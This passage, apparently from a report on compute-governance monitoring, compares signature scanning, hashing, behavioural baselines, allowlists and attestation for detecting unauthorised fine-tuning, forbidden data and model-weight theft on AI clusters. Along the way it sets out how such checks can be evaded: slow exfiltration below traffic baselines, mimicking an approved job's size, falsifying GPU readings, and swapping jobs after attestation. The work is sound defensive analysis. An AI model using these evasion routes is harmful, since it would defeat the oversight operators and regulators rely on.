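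Unauthorised fine-tuning may use the same Python interpreter, PyTorch library and container image as approved work, so a YARA rule that matched PyTorch's training code would flag every approved training job as well. If one job in 10,000 were unauthorised, the rule would detect it but also produce 9,999 false alarms.

A scanner could look for the files of a particular forbidden model, but the first training update would change the parameters, so exact hashes would not match later checkpoints. A baseline is more likely to catch the training job because, as Kimpson's experiments showed, it can detect training without recognising any program. It would still miss a job with the same model size, batch size and number of GPUs as an approved one.

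Behavioural baselines and signature scanning can both miss an approved job that uses forbidden data, because the program and the amount of computation stay the same. An exact hash would identify an unchanged copy of a forbidden dataset, but training software usually converts text into numbers and shuffles the examples, and either step changes the file's hash.

Stealing a 14 GB model over 30 days requires only about 43 kilobits per second, or roughly one ten-millionth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit-per-second link. No baseline of total traffic would detect that. A rule that training machines may contact only a few approved addresses could detect the theft, unless the thief sent the files through one of those addresses.

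### False alarms, upkeep and privacy

Exact hashes produce the fewest false alarms, but broader patterns can be unreliable. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million public YARA rules and tested rules on malicious and harmless files. The rules averaged 99.4 out of 100 on an automated quality check, yet the tests revealed many false alarms and low recall.

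When Google introduced its memory scanner in 2022, it left the feature off by default to avoid false alarms, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. Google Cloud now turns on the scans automatically for customers of its Premium security service.

Frequent scanning also produces more false alarms. A cluster of 10,000 machines scanned every 30 minutes gets 480,000 scans a day, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would cause about five false alarms a day. But these errors are often easier to fix than a baseline's. A rule that matches a harmless library will match it every time, so an analyst only has to correct the rule once. A baseline may raise false alarms for many different reasons. *Towards Robust Real-Time Hardware-based Mobile Malware Detection using Multiple Instance Learning Formulation* (2024) attributes high false-positive rates in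 anomaly detection to varying definitions of "normal".

A scanner's alert is also usually easier to explain. An alert from Google's service includes the type of match and, where possible, the process responsible. An isolation forest gives only a score, so an engineer may have to examine power readings, network traffic and the scheduler's log to find out what happened. Process baselines fall in between, because they can show which program launch was rare.

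Overhead depends more on where the monitor runs than on which method it uses. Google's scanner uses no processor time inside the virtual machine, and NVML readings add little overhead. Scanning every file on a training machine could compete with data loading, and detailed process logging can too.

A scanner needs new rules when malware changes, while a baseline needs new recordings when the approved work or the hardware changes. Clusters can share scanning rules to divide the work, but shared rules can still go out of date. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues found that half of the public collections had been inactive for more than 782 days. A typical rule took 4.2 years to reach other collections after it first appeared. Most clusters would therefore do better with a maintained commercial service than with a large download of public rules.

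Automatic rule-writing may reduce the work. *AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoYara on about 71,000 malware samples collected over eight years and found that AutoYara's clustering often underestimated how varied a malware family was. The paper's improved version increased the rules' coverage by up to 14 percentage points. It still learns from malware that someone has already found, so it would not help against unauthorised use of approved software.

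Memory scanning is the most intrusive method because memory may hold customers' prompts, training data and model parameters. Google Cloud says automated systems process the contents in the region they come from, though findings may be stored elsewhere. Its scanner cannot read Confidential VMs, which are virtual machines that encrypt their memory. Operators can still collect power and network data from outside these machines. Such data reveal less about what the memory holds, but they may expose a model's size or design, which a company might want to keep secret.

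Fuzzy hashes let an operator compare programs without keeping copies of them, but the accompanying records can still reveal a lot. SIREN, for instance, links user accounts to the packages and scientific libraries their jobs use.

### Combining allowlists, attestation and baselines

An allowlist accepts only approved software, whereas a malware scanner looks for known malware. Exact hashes are much more useful in an allowlist because a recompiled miner, whose new hash can evade a list of known miners, will still not be on the list of approved programs. Google's scanner already uses a similar check for the operating system's kernel, comparing the kernel's code in memory with the hashes expected for that version.

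However, every legitimate update also changes the hash. Fuzzy hashes can help an analyst see that an unfamiliar file is probably a new version of an approved program. They should not be used to approve the file automatically, because an intruder could add a small amount of malicious code to an approved program and still produce a similar fuzzy hash.

Attestation provides evidence that a machine loaded the approved software. The machine's hardware signs a record of the software's hashes, and another computer checks the signature before releasing data or accepting the job. Hashes can also identify individual jobs, and Jakobsche and Ciorba cite SPIRE, an identity system that uses them this way.

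A cluster could combine these methods in four steps:

1. Before a job starts, compare the hashes of its container image, script and settings with the approved configuration.
2. Use attestation to check the machine's operating system and monitoring software.
3. While the job runs, scan for known malware and compare its step length, traffic and process chain with a baseline.
4. Compare the machine's own readings with those from network switches and an external power meter.

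The first step could catch unauthorised fine-tuning if the user changed the script or settings. It would not help if the approved script accepted new code while running, as a notebook does. To cover forbidden data, the approved configuration would also need hashes of the data files, and trusted software would have to check each file against its hash whenever the job read it. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 10 TB dataset takes almost three hours, which is reasonable for a fixed dataset but awkward for one that changes daily. Somebody would still have to decide whether the data were acceptable.

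Combining a signature scanner with a behavioural baseline helps most when the two fail for different reasons. If each independently misses 10% of intrusions, only 1% escape both. But if both rely on the same compromised machine, one intruder can disable them or feed them false data. The SANSAR malware hid processes and falsified GPU readings, so a local process scanner and an NVML baseline could both have missed it, and their agreement would not have shown that the machine was clean.

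Scanning from the hypervisor avoids this problem when the intruder controls only the virtual machine. It does not help if the data centre's operator is the suspect, and it cannot be used on machines that run training jobs without a hypervisor. Attestation also has a gap, because a record made at startup stays valid after an intruder exploits a flaw in the running system. Repeatedly checking the kernel's memory can narrow that gap if the check runs outside the intruder's control.

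Even the external measurements can miss a careful substitution. An intruder who takes over the machines after attestation could stop the approved training job and fine-tune a different model of the same size, with the same batch size and division of work. The intruder can make the local logs and scans look normal, while the power meter and network switches correctly record a job that looks just like the approved one.
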